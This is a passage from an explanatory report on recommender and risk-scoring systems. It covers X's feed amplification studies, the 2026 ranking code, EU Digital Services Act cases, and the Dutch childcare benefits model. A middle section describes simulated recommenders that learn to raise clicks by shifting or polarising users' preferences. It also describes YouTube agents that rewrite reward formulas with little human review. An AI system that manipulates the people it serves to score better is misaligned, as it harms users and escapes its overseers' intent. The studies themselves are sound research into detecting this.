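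The two groups weren't isolated from each other either. People in the control group saw what their friends in the ranked group retweeted, which probably made the measured effects smaller than the real ones. Twitter also used the differences between the groups to improve its ranking, so the system it was measuring changed over the years, partly because of the measurement.

Twitter acknowledged the study's limits in a statement of October 2021. It wrote that the study identified what was happening, but that finding out why was much harder because the pattern came from interactions between people and the platform. It said that "further root cause analysis is required" to decide what changes, if any, it should make. Research Live (2021) names the statement's writers as Rumman Chowdhury, a director of software engineering, and Luca Belli, one of the study's authors. Gizmodo quotes Chowdhury as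 saying "we can't model for that" about the way people respond to an algorithm, which describes a lack of effect prediction.

According to the statement, amplification is a problem if the preferential treatment comes from how the company built the algorithm rather than how people interact with it. These two causes are hard to separate. If conservative tweets get more replies and the ranking rewards expected replies, the gap depends on people's behaviour, which Twitter could not change, and on Twitter's decision to reward replies, which it could easily change.

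The other explanation, that the owner understood enough or did not look, fits Twitter in 2021 less well than it fits Facebook. Twitter had kept a control group for years, published an awkward result and offered outside researchers summary data to check it, so its claim that it did not know the cause is believable. But it might have been able to find out, because it already ran other randomised tests of related features and could have tested the parts of the ranking the same way. It does not appear to have published such an analysis before Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022.

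### Later attempts to find a cause

Outside researchers could ask users for their feeds, though they had no control group of two million. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared the ranked and chronological feeds of 806 Americans, recorded at the same moment in February 2023. Tweets in the ranked feeds expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility to the other political side (by 0.24) than those in the chronological feeds. Among political tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.75. These differences suggest that the cause may be a ranking that favours quarrels, as Facebook's seems to have done.

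*Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues, 2025) tested that idea and several others on the same feeds. Three quarters of the participants leaned left, so the researchers matched 188 right-leaning participants with 188 left-leaning participants similar in age, income and other traits. They then labelled accounts as left, right or neutral according to who followed them. Right-leaning accounts again gained from the ranking, even in the feeds of Democrats.

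A regression on 2,667 accounts then estimated how much each characteristic mattered when the others were equal. The characteristics included the account's political leaning, its verification status, how political and how agitating its tweets were, and whether Musk had recently replied to it or retweeted it. Leaning right made no difference to an account's gain. A recent reply or retweet from Musk had the largest positive effect, adding on average about 1.5 viewers among the 376 participants. Accounts that stirred up conflict also gained viewers, while verified businesses and government bodies lost them.

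These characteristics were more common among right-leaning accounts. Musk had interacted with 99 right-leaning accounts, about twice the number expected if he had ignored politics, and with 28 left-leaning ones, about half the number expected. On average, 30 per cent of a right-leaning account's tweets were agitating, compared with 22 per cent for a left-leaning account.

The researchers conclude that right-leaning accounts may have gained because of how they behaved and whom they attracted, and they warn that their findings are not necessarily causal. Some of the causation may indeed run the other way, because Musk reads a feed too and probably replies to accounts that the ranking has already shown him. A language model judged which tweets were agitating, and its labels agreed only moderately well with those of one of the researchers on a sample of 200. The regression explains only about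 a quarter of the variation between accounts. Left-leaning accounts still lost reach after all the adjustments, so the analysis does not show that the feed treated the two sides alike.

Musk's attention also cannot explain the 2020 gap, since he did not yet own the company. Posting style might explain both, but nobody has shown that it does.

Another possible cause is code written specifically to boost Musk's tweets. Platformer alleged at the time that Twitter had added such code, which Musk denied. His account appeared in the chronological feeds of 94 of the 376 participants and in the ranked feeds of 179. In an earlier version of their paper, Milli and colleagues wrote that the ranking amplified him far more than anyone else and that their data seemed to suggest an abnormal boost. If Platformer was right, an engineer deliberately programmed this part of the feed's behaviour, and anyone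 with access to the code could have found it.

Efstratiou and colleagues report that the code Twitter released in March 2023 contained labels for tweets by Democrats, Republicans and Musk. They think the labels were probably for testing and monitoring. If so, staff could easily check how the feed treated tweets from each of the three.

Audits with other methods found that the feed also tailors what people see to their own politics. According to *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems*, ranking raised the visibility of far-left friends by about 22 per cent for far-left participants. There were only 51 such participants, so the true figure could be anywhere from 5 to 43 per cent. For *Auditing Political Exposure Bias*, Ye, Luceri and Ferrara (2024) ran test accounts on X during that year's presidential election. The feeds of new accounts that followed a few partisans quickly filled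 with like-minded voices. Left-leaning test accounts saw less of Musk, among others, than politically balanced ones did. This does not conflict with the finding that ranking raised Musk's reach in 2023, which came from a comparison with a chronological feed.

### The effect on opinions

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) measured how the feed affected people, whereas the studies above measured what people saw. In the summer of 2023, the researchers paid American users to spend about seven weeks on either the ranked or the chronological feed, assigned at random, and 4,965 people finished. X was not involved. About a quarter of the participants had used the chronological feed beforehand, so the researchers could study the effects of switching the ranking on separately from those of switching it off.

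Switching on the ranked feed moved opinions to the right. People who changed to it were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. They were also 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president positively. They did not change their party or become more hostile to the other one.

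Switching the ranking off had no comparable effect in the other direction. The researchers' explanation is that the ranked feed leads people to follow conservative activists, whose posts keep appearing after those people return to the chronological feed. This is a feedback loop through the user's own list of followed accounts. The researchers acknowledge that people who had already chosen the chronological feed may also have differed from the others in ways the survey missed.

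If the explanation is right, Twitter's old control group looks even more valuable, because its members had never had a ranked timeline and the ranking had not directly shaped their lists. Twitter could have asked them the same questions about politics as other users and learned years earlier whether its ranking was changing opinions. The company was unusually well placed to answer this question of effect prediction, which required a survey more than an understanding of the model.

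The experiment found that conservative posts were about 20 per cent more likely to appear in the ranked feed, liberal posts about 3 per cent more likely, and posts by news organisations 58 per cent less likely, but it does not explain why. Gauthier and colleagues also mention a different kind of experiment, in which independent researchers used a browser extension to move hostile and anti-democratic posts up or down within X's feed. This changed how people felt about the opposing party. Because the researchers altered only one aspect of the feed, their experiment came closer to identifying a cause.

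### The ranking system of 2026

By the time that study appeared, X had changed its ranking system. According to the marketing news site PPC Land, Musk promised on 10 January 2026 to publish the new code within seven days and to follow it with monthly releases and notes for developers. The first release came on 19 January and the second on 15 May. The second is the only update listed in the May version of the accompanying guide, xAI's *X For You Feed Algorithm* (2026). xAI is Musk's artificial intelligence company, and its holding company owns X.

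The system first gathers candidate posts and filters out those it should not show, as Facebook's does. The candidates come from accounts the user follows and from the rest of the platform.

A transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, scores the remaining posts. It uses the user's history of likes, replies, shares and other actions to predict how likely the user is to take each of 15 actions on a given post. The score is a weighted sum of these probabilities, as at Facebook in 2018. Blocking or muting the author, reporting the post and marking it as uninteresting have negative weights. The system then lowers the scores of posts by authors who appear repeatedly, adjusts the scores of posts from outside the user's network and picks the posts with the highest scores.

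xAI writes that "We have eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics from the system." A hand-engineered feature is an input that a person designed, such as a count of how often the reader has replied to this author. In the new system, the transformer has to work out from the raw history whether such things matter.

The claim is narrower than it seems. People still wrote the filters and the adjustments for repeated authors and accounts the user doesn't follow. They also chose which 15 actions to predict, and somebody has to decide how much each one counts. Those weights probably affect the feed as much as anything in the transformer, as Facebook's experience with comments suggests. The May release also contains classifiers for spam and policy violations, and a separate component that places advertisements.

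Removing the old features makes the design easier to understand, since engineers have fewer rules to learn, but it probably makes the mechanism harder to understand. An engineer who suspected that an old input favoured hostile accounts could delete it and see what changed. The new model may have learned to favour the same accounts without storing that preference in any one place. Engineers can still remove events from a user's history, or reword a post, and see how the score changes. The histories consist of reactions to posts that earlier versions of the feed selected, so the new model may have learned some of those versions' tendencies.

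### What a reader of the code can learn

The release is generous about the structure of the system and leaves out most of what determines its behaviour.

| Part of the system | What xAI published by May 2026 |
|---|---|
| Order of steps, filters and adjustments | Code and description |
| Actions the model predicts | Full list |
| Weight of each action | The formula, without the values |
| Trained model | A small version with two layers, about 3 GB |
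| Training data | None |

Different values for the missing weights can reverse the ranking, even when the published code stays the same. A quarrelsome post might have a 4 per cent chance of a reply and a 0.2 per cent chance of a report, while a friendly post has a 10 per cent chance of a like. If a like counts for 1, a reply for 10 and a report for −50, the friendly post scores 0.10 and the quarrelsome post scores 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30, so the quarrelsome post ranks first. If a report counts for −300 instead, the quarrelsome post scores 0.40 − 0.60 = −0.20 and ranks below the friendly one.

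X left the file with the weights out of the January release, citing security. The public knew more about the weights in 2023, when Twitter first published code. CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, criticised that release for lacking key parameters, model weights and data. But it also pointed to an accompanying file in which, taken at face value, a like was worth half a retweet and a reply 27 retweets.

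Readers of the 2026 code can check whether it contains an explicit rule that favours a party or the owner. This check is useful after the dispute over Musk's tweets, but only if X runs the code it publishes, which outsiders can't verify. Even if the code has no such rule, the feed could still favour a group, because a model can learn to do so without a rule that mentions that group.

The published description gives little support for a suggestion by The Decoder, a technology news site, that the Grok chatbot's bias might show up in the new scorer. X adapted the chatbot's type of network for recommendations, but any political opinions would have to come from the training rather than the network's design, and the scorer is trained on people's behaviour on the platform.

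The transformer scores each post separately, so a post's score doesn't depend on which other posts are in the same batch. This makes individual scores easier to explain. X's staff have the full model, the weights and users' histories, so they could recalculate a score and find out which past actions raised it. Outsiders can try this on the small model, but they can't know whether the large one behaves the same way.

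### What EU law requires of recommender systems

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to disclose and test more than X has chosen to publish. Article 27 requires online platforms to state the main parameters of their recommender systems in plain language in their terms and conditions. They must include the most significant criteria, the reasons for their relative importance, and any options users have to change the parameters. The article does not require platforms to disclose numerical weights.

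The other duties apply only to very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires them to assess the systemic risks of their services every year, and before they launch anything likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, children and mental health. Platforms must consider how their recommender systems contribute to these risks. Article 35 requires them to take reasonable and effective measures against the risks they find, which can include testing and changing the recommender.

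Article 38 gives users at least one version of each recommender that does not rely on profiling them. A chronological feed of followed accounts is the obvious way to comply. In the 2023 experiment, switching off the ranked feed did not undo its effects, which suggests that this protection comes late for people who already use that feed.

Article 40 lets regulators demand data and require a platform to explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of its algorithms. It also lets vetted researchers request internal data to study systemic risks, and entitles a wider group of researchers to data already public on the platform.

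These articles require a platform to understand its system's design, as X's staff should, and to make a serious attempt to predict its effects. They don't require it to know what its model computes. Chowdhury may have been right that a company cannot model how people will respond to an algorithm, but under Article 34 that is a reason to run tests and measure the results. The individual's right to an explanation of a decision comes from other laws, which a later section covers.

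### The Commission's investigations

The European Commission, which enforces these duties, opened a case against X in December 2023 that covered the risks from X's recommender system. The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok* reports that the Commission extended the case to the Grok-based ranking on 26 January 2026, a week after X had published its new code. On the same day, the Commission opened a second case over sexualised images that users had made with the Grok chatbot. *Έρευνα στα συστήματα συστάσεων Grok και X βάσει του DSA*, from the Cypriot news site SigmaLive, reports that the second case concerns the duties to assess and reduce risks under Articles 34 and 35, and whether X sent the Commission a risk assessment before launching the chatbot's new functions.

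The only fine so far, €120 million in December 2025, was for other failings. *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (Fabbri, 2026) analyses the decision, which a US congressional committee released although the Commission had not published it. The Commission objected to X's blue verification marks, its archive of advertisements and its restrictions on researchers' access to public data. The restrictions matter here because several of the studies above depended on posts collected from the platform. The decision also describes a ranking rule that did not have to be learned from data. X shows paying subscribers' replies more prominently, and more expensive subscriptions give a greater advantage.

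In July 2026 the Commission approved X's plan for complying with the Act, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026). The plan presumably addresses the violations in the December decision. On 3 December 2026 the legal scholar Suzanne Vergnolle still described the Grok image case as a test the Commission had yet to pass (Vergnolle (2026), *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*). The Commission does not appear to have reached a finding on X's recommender system by then, three years after it began investigating.

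The European Commission has moved faster against other feeds. MediaPost's *EU Commission* (2026) reports that in July 2026 it found that the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook, including their personalised recommendations, violated the Act. In November it announced a preliminary finding, in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, that TikTok's recommender breached the Act by drawing users into "rabbit holes". Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026) describes this finding as an instruction to change the feed. Both findings concern a feed's effects on its users, which a regulator can establish without knowing how the model works. For X, the most useful evidence would be a new version of the comparison that Twitter began in 2016, with a control group of accounts that have never had the Grok-based ranking.

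## Experiments in which recommender systems learn to change their users

The 2023 experiment on X found that a ranked feed can change whom people follow and some of their political opinions. Those changes may have been accidental, but a recommender system could also learn to change people if doing so makes them click more. Three simulation studies show how this can happen, and they matter more now that YouTube and other platforms let language models redesign recommenders.

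### Two ways to get a better score

A news app may judge its recommender by how often it correctly predicts what readers will click. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) point out in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* that such a system can improve its score by predicting readers better or by making them easier to predict. If a reader clicks on political stories half the time, apparently at random, any forecast about him will be wrong about half the time. If a month of angry stories leads him to click on nine out of ten, predicting a click every time is right 90 per cent of the time. The score rises just as it would with a better model, and it also rises if unpredictable readers leave. A system trained to maximise clicks can similarly improve its score by changing its audience, because some people are easier to please than others.

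The objective measures only the result, so it doesn't distinguish between these routes. The problem also extends beyond media. A fraud model shapes its own data by influencing whom inspectors check, and a chatbot trained on user ratings could raise them by changing what users like. The change isn't always bad. Krueger and his co-authors give the example of a collision alarm, which makes its own predictions false by helping drivers avoid the crash.

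### A two-step example

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, simulated a political news feed. One simulated reader, who leans moderately left, has a 30 per cent chance of clicking a left-wing post and a 10 per cent chance of clicking a right-wing one, but seeing a right-wing post makes him more likely to click left-wing posts afterwards. Suppose that one right-wing post doubles his chance of clicking a left-wing post, to 60 per cent (the doubling is invented), and that the app has two posts to show him.

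| First post | Second post | Expected clicks |
|---|---|---|
| Left-wing (0.3) | Left-wing (0.3) | 0.6 |
| Right-wing (0.1) | Left-wing (0.6) | 0.7 |

A short-sighted learner counts only the next click, so it compares 0.3 with 0.1 and starts with the left-wing post. A far-sighted learner also counts later clicks, so it compares 0.6 with 0.7 and starts with the right-wing post, even though the reader will probably ignore it.

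Engineers choose a discount factor, γ, which sets how much a click one step later counts relative to a click now. Starting with the left-wing post is worth 0.3 + 0.3γ, and starting with the right-wing post is worth 0.1 + 0.6γ. Starting with the right-wing post is therefore worth more whenever γ is above two thirds.

With thirty posts instead of two, a much smaller effect is enough. Showing the right-wing post still loses 0.2 expected clicks, but 29 posts now follow it. If it permanently raised the reader's chance of clicking left-wing posts from 30 to 31 per cent, a change nobody would notice in a single reader, it would bring in 29 × 0.01 = 0.29 extra clicks, more than the 0.2 lost.

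### When short-sighted training fails

An obvious precaution is to train the system to count only the next click. Krueger and colleagues tested this with a game in which a learner plays against its own previous move. Cooperating loses the learner half a point now and adds a full point in the next round, so it is worthwhile only for a learner that looks ahead. The researchers set the learner to count only the current round, and on its own it almost never cooperated, as intended.

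The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many copies of a model side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each copy's training still counted only the current round, but in large populations the copies often cooperated. A copy that had cooperated in one round started the next with an advantage, so the selection could favour cooperation even though the copy's own training did not. The incentive had already been there, but the simpler training procedure had hidden it. Another standard method, without the copying, produced cooperation most of the time in 10 of 30 runs, though only from starting conditions that the researchers had picked.

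The same researchers built a toy news feed with ten types of reader and ten types of article. Whenever a reader sees an article at the top of the feed, readers of that type become more interested in articles of that type. Reader types that like what they see also visit more often. A small neural network learned to predict clicks, in 20 trials with population-based training and 20 without.

With population-based training, predictions became accurate sooner, but readers' interests drifted faster and further. The mix of readers also changed faster, and typically only one type remained after a few hundred steps. Among models of equal accuracy, population-based training was associated with more drift above about 60 per cent accuracy and less drift below it. An early test on a weak model could therefore have wrongly suggested that the method reduces drift.

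Adding this technique changes neither the data nor the objective, so a developer could understand the design completely and still not expect readers to drift more. The researchers tried to fix this by rotating the copies between separate groups of readers, so that no copy would benefit from changes it had made itself. This worked in the game but not in the news feed, where the groups came to differ and needed different recommendations.

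### A system that polarised its readers

Kasirzadeh and Evans studied reinforcement learning, the usual way to train a far-sighted system. The software tries out actions and learns from rewards which ones lead to the highest total over time. The experiment used five simulated readers, ranging from strongly left to strongly right. The system showed each reader thirty posts in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. Each click earned one point, and the discount factor γ was 0.999, so later clicks counted almost as much as immediate ones. When a partisan reader saw a post from the opposing side, the simulation multiplied his chance of clicking his own side's posts by a random factor that averaged more than 1, but the chance could not exceed 75 per cent.

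The system had no information about readers' opinions or about this effect. It recorded only how many posts from each source it had shown and how many the reader had clicked. After training, the researchers ran 10,000 sessions with each reader. Left-leaning readers mostly got left-wing and centrist posts in the first quarter of a session, which revealed their leaning. In the second quarter they mostly got right-wing posts, which they rarely clicked. In the second half they mostly got left-wing posts, which they now clicked more often. Right-leaning readers got the reverse. The centrist, who could not be polarised in the simulation, mostly got posts he liked from the start. The system used the same strategy on readers who were not part of its training.

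A crude comparison program earned similar rewards by showing random posts for the first third of the session and then showing only posts from the source with the best click rate. Kasirzadeh and Evans find the result more worrying for this reason, because training repeatedly produced the polarising strategy when a safer one would have done about as well. But the comparison is imperfect, because about three of the program's ten random posts came from the opposing side, so it also polarised its readers a little and gained clicks from doing so.

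Under one proposed definition, a recommender exploits "user tampering" if the same training would have produced different recommendations in a world where recommendations could not change anyone's preferences. Researchers can create that world only in a simulation, by switching the effect off, so an outsider who suspects tampering on a live platform has no direct way to prove it.

### Estimating the change before release

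Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) asked in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* whether a company could predict such changes before releasing a system. They represented each simulated user's taste as a direction on a circle and made users' choices less random in some parts of the circle than in others. A recommender could get more engagement from users whose tastes had moved to those less random parts.

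They then used three standards to judge the items that users picked. The first was the user's taste at that moment, which is what engagement measures. The second was the taste the user started with. The third was the taste the user would have developed with a recommender that showed items at random, which the researchers used as a rough stand-in for having no recommender.

| Recommender | Current taste | Starting taste | Taste after random items |
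|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Far-sighted | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Far-sighted, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The far-sighted system got 31 per cent more engagement than the short-sighted one by moving users' tastes to a single point. Judged by users' original tastes, the items they chose had slightly negative value. A company that looked only at engagement would release this system. The short-sighted system moved users' tastes in the same direction, though less strongly, so even a short-sighted system that works as intended can still change its users.

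For the last row, the researchers trained the system on all three standards with equal weight. They describe the loss of engagement as slight, but engagement was about 30 per cent lower than with the ordinary far-sighted system, a drop that would matter to a commercial platform.

These figures use the simulation's true preferences, which no company has. So Carroll and his co-authors also trained a model on 7,500 recorded sessions of ten choices each, and used it to estimate how tastes would change under a new recommender. The model correctly ranked the penalised system above the unpenalised one, and a company using it would have picked the better system. But the company would have underestimated how bad the unpenalised system was, because the model estimated its total over the three standards at 8.91, when the true figure was 6.33.

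The method needs a formula for how tastes turn into choices, and the researchers acknowledge that real tastes are more complicated. A random feed is also a questionable standard, because someone who takes up cooking after good recommendations has moved away from that standard too, and may be glad of the change. The method is therefore better at flagging changes for a person to review than at deciding which ones are harmful. Even so, it weakens the claim that nobody can predict a recommender's effects before release, because platforms already record the data it needs.

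### Evidence from real people

In all three simulations, the researchers programmed the simulated users to change in response to recommendations. The results show that an ordinary learning algorithm may exploit such changes if they increase its reward and training can detect the increase. The simulations can't establish how strongly real people respond, or whether a live system could detect the increase among everything else that affects clicks.

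There is field evidence that changing what people are shown can change them. Carroll and colleagues cite earlier research in which such changes affected people's behaviour, mood, beliefs or preferences. The X experiment affected users' political opinions and which accounts they followed, but not their party choice or hostility to the other side. Kasirzadeh and Evans based their polarisation effect on research by Christopher Bail and others, who found that exposure to opposing views can increase polarisation.

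Other evidence is more mixed. Krueger and colleagues cite Flaxman and Goel's study of 50,000 American internet users, which found that use of social media and search engines was associated with greater ideological distance between people but also with more exposure to opposing views. Use of these services may not have caused either.

It is much harder to show that a live recommender learned to change people because changing them increased its reward. Carroll and his co-authors wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much manipulation occurs in practice. The X experiment doesn't resolve the question, since it compared a ranked feed with a chronological one. A better test would randomly assign people to one of two versions of the same recommender for several months, one optimizing for long-term reward and the other for immediate reward, and compare their tastes outside the platform.

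### Reinforcement learning at YouTube

Platforms could run this test, because some of them use reinforcement learning on live users. Kasirzadeh and Evans cite Facebook's publications on the subject from 2018 and 2020. More recently, *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (2026), by Wang, Wu and colleagues at Google, describes the model that ranks videos on YouTube's watch page. The model estimates the long-term value of showing videos in a given order, using a reward calculated from what people do during a session.

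YouTube's real goal is users' long-term satisfaction, which takes days or weeks to show up in its metrics and is hard to measure even then. The Google engineers acknowledge that a model can get better at earning a badly defined reward while users become less satisfied. Optimisation therefore happens at two levels: the model learns to increase its reward, and engineers test different rewards, network designs and training methods to see which versions do best on the company's main metrics in live tests. Google now uses language models for much of the engineers' part of this work.

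One agent, a language model with access to tools, proposes changes of about ten lines of code, trains the altered models and scores them on recorded data. Another agent ranks these models once a day, starts live tests of the best and ends the tests of those that fall behind. The agents run on the order of 100 experiments a week, compared with one to ten for engineers working by hand. The language models cost about $20,000 over six months.

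The agents' changes include new reward formulas. One agent searched users' records for signals of satisfaction and added a factor for whether the user is actively engaging with content on the site. This raised YouTube's site-wide metric by 0.05 per cent and the metric for that part of the site by 0.17 per cent. These gains are small, but on average the agents' changes beat 64 per cent of the team's manual launches from the previous six months on the site-wide metric. The published formula doesn't show what its other terms stand for, so outsiders can't judge what the new reward encourages.

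YouTube's arrangement resembles the one in which Krueger and colleagues found hidden incentives. In both, an outer process selects among learners by their results, and at YouTube those results extend beyond a single session. A live test can reward a model for changing people, whereas scoring on recorded data can't, because those people have already acted. If a new reward formula makes users' tastes easier to serve during the test, its metrics rise and it is more likely to be chosen. Human engineers who choose between versions by their test results create the same pressure, but they try far fewer versions. Wang and colleagues report business metrics but no measure of changes in users' interests, so their results don't show whether the system changed those interests.

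### What the engineers still review

At YouTube, people are required only to give the first agent a research idea and to review the metrics from the live tests at the end. People have also set limits on certain metrics, and the agents work within them.

*AgentX* (2026), by a team at the Chinese short-video platform Kuaishou, describes a similar system in which people are more involved. They review proposals before the agents write any code, and review changes again before they go live. The system also rewrites its agents' instructions based on past trials. In three weeks it turned 374 ideas into 10 changes fit for launch and raised the time people spent in the app by 0.561 per cent. Fewer than 3 per cent of the ideas succeeded, which fits the warning in *RecHarness* (2026) that agents left free to choose what to try waste many costly experiments.

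Meta is automating the ranking of advertisements in the same way. *Ranking Engineer Agent (REA)* (2026) introduces an agent for improving Meta's ads models. According to Meta's *KernelEvolve* (2026), this agent designs, runs and analyses experiments on its own. In September 2026, a team of 38 at Meta followed with *Agentic ML Exploration (A-MLE) for Ads Ranking*, which describes agents that do this work across a range of models in use.

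In the systems described earlier, people wrote the design and training filled in the weights. Now software also writes part of the design, including part of the objective, so developers can lose design understanding as well. They can avoid this, since a ten-line change is short enough to read and YouTube's agents attach an explanation to each one, although that explanation is only the language model's guess about why the change might help. An engineer who approves a new reward on its metrics alone, without reading the change, knows that it worked but may not know what it rewards.

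She could also ask for a measure of how far users' interests have drifted to be added to the metrics that YouTube's agents already have to keep within limits. Measuring the drift would take little work for a company that runs a hundred experiments a week. Acting on it might lose YouTube a lot of engagement if real users are anything like Carroll's simulated ones. The penalty in that experiment reduced engagement by about 30 per cent, and YouTube launches changes for gains of a fraction of 1 per cent.

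## The Dutch childcare benefits risk model

From 2013 to 2020, the Dutch tax authorities used a profiling system called the risk classification model to help decide whose applications for childcare benefit to check before paying. The public learned of it through a scandal in which officials wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud. The most detailed account of how it worked is *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a report that the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority, finished in July 2020.

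About 583,000 households were receiving the benefit at the time. The tax authorities' benefits office pays it in advance and works out the exact amount after the year ends, so a family that makes a mistake on its application may later have to repay a large sum. The office's director told the regulator that the model was meant to catch such mistakes early. But the office was also under political pressure to find fraud. This pressure had grown since 2011 and grew further after a criminal gang brought people over from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses and collected benefits in their names.

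### How the model selected applications

The model scored new applications and changes to existing ones before the office's software, once a month, turned draft decisions into formal ones and prepared the payments. It used several dozen indicators, such as the distance between the family's home and the childcare centre. The Dutch finance ministry later confirmed to parliament that income and family composition were also among them. Another was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Someone with both Dutch and Turkish nationality counted as Dutch, and the model did not distinguish between foreign nationalities.

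Each indicator contributed points, and the model converted the total into a risk score between 0 and 1. Each month, case workers received the 100 applications with the highest scores. The office also said that in principle it checked every application above 0.8 and then the next highest. The two accounts are consistent only if no more than about 100 applications a month scored above 0.8.

When an application received a high score, the office could withhold payment and usually asked the family for documents. A case worker then approved or corrected the application, and the office paid any arrears. The case worker did not know which indicators had produced the score. This made the check less useful, because a reviewer who knew that the travel distance looked odd could have started with the address. It also created a risk of automation bias, since the case worker knew only that the software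 had flagged the file as suspicious.

### Eight scorecards in three years

According to the regulator, the model changed through retraining. Each training run compared examples of correct and incorrect applications and produced a scorecard, a list of indicators with the points for each. The office then used the scorecard on a whole month's applications. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) instead describes the model as a black box with a self-learning algorithm that changed "independently and autonomously", and proposes a ban on such algorithms in important government decisions. The office's own staff also called the model self-learning.

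The regulator obtained eight scorecards: four from 2016, three months apart, and one each from August 2017, May 2018, October 2018 and April 2019. Its account contains no evidence that the points changed between training runs. The irregular gaps suggest that staff decided when to retrain, though the regulator doesn't identify them in its description of the training.

A scorecard is also easy to read. The May 2018 scorecard gives 8 points for one value of the nationality indicator and −1 for the other. The printed extract labels these values only as 1 and 0, but the director said that not having Dutch nationality raised the risk, so the nine-point difference presumably counted against foreigners.

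Suppose, using invented totals, that a Polish mother's application has 60 points and the hundredth-highest application that month has 55. If she had been Dutch, she would have had 51 points, and the model would not have selected her. The office could have done this subtraction for every family it selected to find how many checks nationality had caused. Nobody knows that number now. Amnesty International explains in *Veelgestelde vragen over het rapport Xenofobe Machines*, a set of questions and answers about its report, that parents' files contained nothing about how or why the system had selected them.

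The model was a black box to parents and case workers only because the office did not show them the scorecard. This is secrecy, one of Jenna Burrell's three forms of opacity. Scale was not the obstacle, because the scorecard's few dozen rows of points fit on a page or two. The people who trained the model understood how it worked and could have explained any individual score.

The office kept no records of the model's training before March 2016, so the regulator could not verify the tax authorities' statement that the model had used nationality since 2013. The design was better documented. The papers the government released in November 2021, listed in Rijksoverheid's *Kamerbrief over openbaarmaking risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen* (2021), include a 30-page work description from March 2014 and a 75-page data protection assessment.

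A scorecard shows how much an indicator counts, but not why it predicts mistakes. In October 2018 nationality disappeared from the scorecard because it no longer added predictive value in training. The tax authorities said this was because better public information and an improved application form had reduced the number of mistakes. That may be part of the reason, but an indicator also stops adding value when other indicators carry the same information, as jobs and salaries did in the lender's model in the first section. If income and family composition had taken over, foreigners could have kept getting high scores even though nationality was no longer on the scorecard. The office could have found out by comparing foreigners' average scores before and after the change.

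### What the tax authorities told the regulator

In April 2017 the regulator received a tip that the benefits office was recording the second nationality of Dutch parents and checking foreigners more often. In July the tax authorities replied that they had no data on second nationalities and did not use nationality to select people for extra checks. Both statements were wrong, because the office's database still contained second nationalities and the nationality indicator had been on the scorecards since at least March 2016. In April 2019 the director admitted that the reply had been incorrect or incomplete.

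Whoever wrote the letter could have answered the question about selection just by reading a list, though in an organisation as large as the tax authorities they may not have known what was on the scorecards. Nextens' *Fiscus werkte tegen in het onderzoek van de Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens* quotes the regulator's chair, Aleid Wolfsen, as saying that the tax authorities had wrong-footed his investigators several times and had not always told the truth straight away.

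The government gave another incomplete answer in November 2021, when a member of parliament asked whether the office was using self-learning models to assess applications. The Ministerie van Financiën later acknowledged that it had wrongly left out a model that predicted which families would have trouble with repayments and also used indicators and risk scores. The scandal had already brought down a cabinet when the question was asked, so officials preparing for questions about such models had good reason to look for others.

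### How fraud checks can produce their own evidence

A profiling system can create a feedback loop if officials train it on the results of checks that it selected. Suppose two groups of applicants, A and B, make mistakes equally often, but officials check group B twice as often because of an earlier fraud case.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True error rate | 5% | 5% |
| Checks | 100 | 200 |
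| Errors found | 5 | 10 |
| Errors per check | 5% | 5% |

A model trained on the number of errors rates group B as twice as risky as group A. If the office divides its next 300 checks in proportion to these ratings, group A again gets 100 and group B gets 200. Officials again find 5 errors in group A and 10 in group B, so the ratio never changes, even though neither group is more careless than the other. A model trained on errors per check rates the groups equally, because the result is 5 ÷ 100 = 0.05 for group A and 10 ÷ 200 = 0.05 for group B.

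Developers can easily train on bare counts by accident. Suppose each group submits 1,000 applications and the training data treat every unchecked application as correct. Group A then seems to have an error rate of 5 ÷ 1,000 = 0.5 per cent, and group B a rate of 10 ÷ 1,000 = 1 per cent. The developer has calculated rates instead of using counts, but the rates still depend on how often officials checked each group's applications.

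The Dutch office sent its case workers the applications with the highest scores, which can be worse than dividing the checks in proportion. If group membership were the only indicator, group B would get all 300 checks in the next round. Officials would find 15 errors there and none in group A, and errors per check would no longer help because nobody would have checked group A. The usual remedy is to also check a random sample of applications and estimate each group's error rate from that sample alone.

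Whether the Dutch model contained such a loop depends on where its examples of correct applications came from, which the regulator does not specify in its description of the training. Going by the names of two files released in 2021, Eerste Kamer's *Halfproduct Terugkoppeling vorige acties* (2021) is a partly processed file of feedback from previous actions, and Eerste Kamer's *Bron data Terugkoppeling steekproef* (2021) is source data with feedback from a sample. The office therefore seems to have collected both the kind of data that can cause a loop and the kind that can correct it, but the names don't show how it used either.

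In the example, group B's rating never falls, so the removal of nationality as an indicator in 2018 is mild evidence against a permanent loop for that indicator. The evidence would be stronger if other indicators could not have taken its place.

### Why the nationality indicator was discriminatory

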